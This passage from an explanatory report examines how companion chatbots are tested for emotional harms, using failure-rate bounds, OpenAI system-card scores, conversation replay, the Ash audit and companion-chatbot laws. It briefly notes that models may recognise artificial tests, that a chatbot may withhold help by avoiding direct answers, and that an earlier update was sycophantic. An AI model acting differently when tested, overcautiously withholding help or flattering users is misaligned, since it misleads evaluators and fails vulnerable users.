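If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of 1,300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^1,300. With a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 27%, so a clean result would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 0.23%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate a clean result would be less than 5% likely. For *n* clean tests, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

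At a rate of 0.23%, a million comparable risky conversations would produce about 2,300 failures. The real number could be far lower, but the test can't rule out 2,300. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among the 1,300 conversations would raise the bound to 0.36%, and five would raise it to about 0.8%.

The total also doesn't show how little testing each harm received. CompanionEval has 100 settings for each of its 13 harms, so a chatbot that passes every manipulation test could still give manipulative replies up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. If the LLM judge catches only half of the manipulative replies, that upper bound doubles to 6%.

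These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about another. Conversations with the same persona aren't independent, because they share a background, a way of speaking and often a character card. A standard correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per persona and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 130 personas, ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,300 conversations count as only about 350 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.85%. A company that found no failures can't estimate the correlation from its results, so it has to assume one. It will usually learn more by writing new personas than by running the same ones again.

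The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Pre-release tests across the industry generally use prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI. Failures should therefore be rarer in ordinary chat, but users will bring up problems no tester thought of, which the bound doesn't cover.

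### The scores OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is an early example of published release testing for emotional harms. It compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. An LLM judge determined the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
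| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Intention to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The August model's 73% failure rate on mental health therefore applies to these difficult conversations, not to ordinary ones.

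Choosing test cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and that their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second 0.9, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it may still account for some of the gain.

OpenAI estimates that failures involving emotional reliance and mental health fell substantially in actual ChatGPT use, but less than they did on the tests. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 95% on the tests and by an estimated 80% or so in actual use. For mental health, the reductions were 90% and about 65%. The two figures for self-harm were close, at about 61% on the tests and 65% in actual use, though the second also includes the effect of other safeguards.

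OpenAI also reports "over 95% reliability" on long conversations selected because they were likely to go wrong, but it doesn't define reliability. If 95% of whole conversations were safe, one in 20 failed. If instead 95% of individual replies were safe and failures were independent, 87% of conversations with 40 replies would contain at least one failure.

Clinicians also do not always agree on what counts as a failure. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 0.976 therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's written definitions. Another panel of experts, using its own definitions, could give the model a noticeably different score.

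#### Scores that fell in newer models

By 2026 OpenAI had added simulated users that respond to the model and try to provoke bad replies. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages in these conversations that followed policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
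| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on all three tests. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on mental health but had the lowest self-harm score of the five models. Two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, scored 0.947 and 0.905 on self-harm. A company choosing a model for its companion chatbot therefore can't assume that the newest or most capable one will be the safest.

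OpenAI gave ChatGPT a separate version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this version scored 0.901 on the self-harm test with simulated users, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, which means the share of messages that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. On OpenAI's other self-harm test, which uses fixed conversations and scores only the last reply, the score barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. A company that relied on the fixed test would have missed the decline.

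OpenAI released the model anyway. It had observed no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. Real conversations are more typical of ordinary use than an adversarial simulation, so the decision may have been right. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI doesn't report how many the online test included. If there were few, the test could easily have missed an increase.

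The same document contains OpenAI's first scores for users under 18. On eating disorders, the new model scored 0.808 and the old one scored 0.635. OpenAI nevertheless reports no statistically significant differences, which suggests that the test set is small.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests with simulated users. It adds tests in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran these new tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, much like its safety summaries, so those runs test the safeguard as well as the model.

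All of these scores are for a general assistant without a companion's character card or stored memories. Meta and CHAI have publicly explained how their safeguards are meant to work, but those explanations don't establish how often the safeguards fail. It is unclear whether any major companion company publishes scores comparable to OpenAI's.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing product can make its tests more typical of real use by drawing on past conversations. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed GPT-5.5's last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. OpenAI then labelled the new replies with an automatic system to forecast how often the model would break each policy after release.

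The forecast from the replay was that disallowed mental health replies would fall from about 0.03% of turns to 0.02%. With the adversarial simulated users, GPT-5.5 broke policy in 18% of its messages and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.9%. Both methods showed an improvement, but the old model's failure rate was about 600 times as high with the simulated users as in the replay. The 0.02% figure is more useful for estimating harm in ordinary use, where it would mean about 200 disallowed replies per million turns. The simulated users are better for finding out what those replies might look like.

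Replay can also be a better guide than challenging prompts to whether a problem is growing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looked at categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance. One possible reason is that models can sometimes recognise an artificial test, and replayed conversations looked much more like real use by this measure.

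Replay has limits that matter for companion chatbots. It tests one reply, so it can't show where a new model would have taken the conversation over the following month. The earlier messages come from the old model and may contain its mistakes. A company launching its first app has no conversations to replay, and a company that has them would be reusing its users' most private messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), which seems right.

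### What 20,000 real conversations revealed

The study of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, compared benchmark results with what happened in the released product. Ash has specialised safety training, so we can't assume a romantic companion app would get the same results, but a companion company could use the same method.

Stamatis and colleagues first tested Ash's model alone, without its filter or crisis banners. Ash and all the general models scored close to 100% on two of the four benchmarks, so those two were too easy to be informative. On a third, with 30 risky prompts repeated 100 times each, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general models. Ash's rate was 9.9% for substance use, 8.4% for eating disorders and 0.4% for self-harm.

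The remaining benchmark measured how often the models answered questions about suicide directly. Ash did so least often, including when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. It answered that question directly in 25% of runs, compared with 74% to 100% for the general models. A company that rewarded its chatbot for avoiding direct answers could end up with one that withholds help.

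The released product adds the separate risk monitor. When the monitor confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and checks the model's replies more closely for up to five turns. The model doesn't have to change the subject, so it can continue a calm conversation about an old suicide attempt while the banner is on screen.

In the audit of 20,000 real conversations, an LLM judge selected which ones psychologists would check. The model made up for nearly all of the monitor's misses, but in three conversations the user had disclosed self-harm and neither the monitor nor the model provided crisis resources.

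Those three failures produce very different rates depending on the denominator.

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations flagged by the judge | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed risks that the monitor had missed | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% failure rate, but at least 264 of those 800 conversations involved no risk, so Ash couldn't have failed in them. In their methods section, they define the main measure as a share of confirmed cases, which would make it 3.75%. That figure overstates the failure rate of the product as a whole because it leaves out the cases the monitor caught. If all 456 of those cases involved real risk, the rate among detected risks would be about 0.56%.

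The researchers also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the upper bound on failures is 0.5% of all conversations. However, only 1% of the conversations carried any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in such conversations. The larger audit makes a rate that high unlikely, but the random sample alone is much too small to exclude it.

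The audit and the benchmarks can't be compared directly, because the benchmarks counted harmful replies from the model, while the audit counted how often the whole product failed to provide crisis resources. The audit also didn't cover eating disorders or drugs, the two topics on which the model had done worst. A missing hotline number doesn't always lead to the worst outcome, either. In one of the three failures, the user later wrote that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away.

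Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. They had reason to want a low number, but they published enough detail for readers to calculate the less favorable ones. The users had all agreed to share their data for research, and people who declined may talk to Ash differently.

### Why a new model needs new tests

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went through 14 scripted conversations five times, on topics including grief, self-harm and romantic attachment to the chatbot. An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

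| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o showed nearly the same empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. The weighted total, which combines these three scores with three others, did not differ significantly between the models, so a company that looked only at the total would have concluded that nothing important had changed.

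The models' scores differed more in some conversations than they did on average. In one, a 17-year-old described a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o did better, scoring 9.68 for advice safety to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. A companion app that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini would have become safer for the first user and less safe for the second.

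The scores come from a platform that belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had compared them with experts' ratings. Each conversation was run only five times, so the individual results are also uncertain. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, so some of the differences may come from its size. These limitations don't change the practical point that a model can improve on one harm and get worse on another, and the company won't find out unless it tests both again. OpenAI's own falling self-harm scores support this.

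### A release procedure

No published study has tested a complete release procedure for companion chatbots. The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on how these products fail and what tests can detect.

Before running any tests, the company should write down the highest failure rate it will accept for each harm. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose limits that its product already meets. The limits can differ by harm. For encouragement of self-harm, a company might accept no more than one failure in 1,000 risky conversations, which takes about 3,000 independent conversations without a failure to establish. For possessive replies to a user who mentions a friend, it might accept 2%, which takes about 150. These limits depend on how bad each harm is and how much testing the company is willing to pay for, so no test can determine them.

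It also needs limits on unhelpfulness, such as how often the app may refuse a request for support or interrupt an ordinary conversation with a crisis message. Without them, the easiest way for a chatbot to pass would be to avoid every difficult subject. A good result on one harm should never compensate for a bad result on another, so the company shouldn't combine the results into one score.

The company then tests the full product, with its character cards, memory, filters and crisis responses switched on. The simulated users should include some who disclose things gradually and some whose problems are moderate. Clinicians should check a random sample of the judge's labels for each harm so the company can correct the failure rates for the judge's mistakes. If the app exceeds a limit, the company fixes it and tests with new conversations, because rerunning the old ones would mostly show whether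 the fix worked on them.

An app that passes can go to a small group of adults first. This is useful for finding common problems, such as clingy goodbyes, but not rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people try the app for four weeks and, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. That is 15 people a week, or at most 60 over the four weeks. If the app handled all 60 well, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 5%. A limited release therefore can't replace the earlier tests for suicide and self-harm.

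Once the app is open to everyone, the company should regularly audit real conversations, as the Ash researchers did. The audit should include a random sample as well as conversations flagged by a filter, because the flagged ones alone would leave out any the filter missed. Few people in a random sample will be at risk, so the company can add conversations that a separate judge marks as suspicious, provided it reports the two groups separately. It should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw an update, and keep the previous version ready. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o within days of completing the sycophantic update, partly because it still had that version.

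Any change that could affect the chatbot's replies should trigger new tests. When the underlying model changes, the company should run the full set on both the old and new versions and compare the results. A company that rents its model from another developer should expect that developer to decide when the model changes, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. After a change to a character card, the memory or a filter's threshold, the company can start with a shorter set aimed at the harms the change is most likely to affect. On a platform where users write the characters, the company can't test every card thoroughly, but it can run the short set before it recommends a character and the full set on the most popular ones.

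Where a change will noticeably alter how a companion behaves, the company should also give users notice, as the distress over Replika's update showed.

### What the law requires before launch

Most of the laws written for companion chatbots require companies to have certain protections, without requiring evidence that these work.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, allows a company to operate a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. The company must publish details of the protocol and disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, it must report its crisis referrals to the state each year. SB 243 does not require a test before launch or set a minimum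 share of crises that the protocol must catch.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, referrals to crisis services, and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person. A company could satisfy the wording of both laws with a protocol it has never tried on a simulated user. California's annual reports won't reveal this either, because a count of referrals leaves out the people the app failed to refer.

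Australia's industry codes, which have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, focus on keeping sexual content and self-harm material away from children, largely through age checks. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, takes this approach further. If it becomes law as introduced, it will require age verification and ban AI companions for minors.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, appear to come closest to requiring evidence. Under the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment and submit the report to the provincial regulator when it launched such a service, when new technology substantially changed the service, and when it passed a million registered users. The second trigger resembles retesting after a change of model. But a security assessment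 can consist largely of descriptions of safeguards, so it may not reveal that a companion discourages someone from seeing their friends unless the regulator expects test results for that harm.
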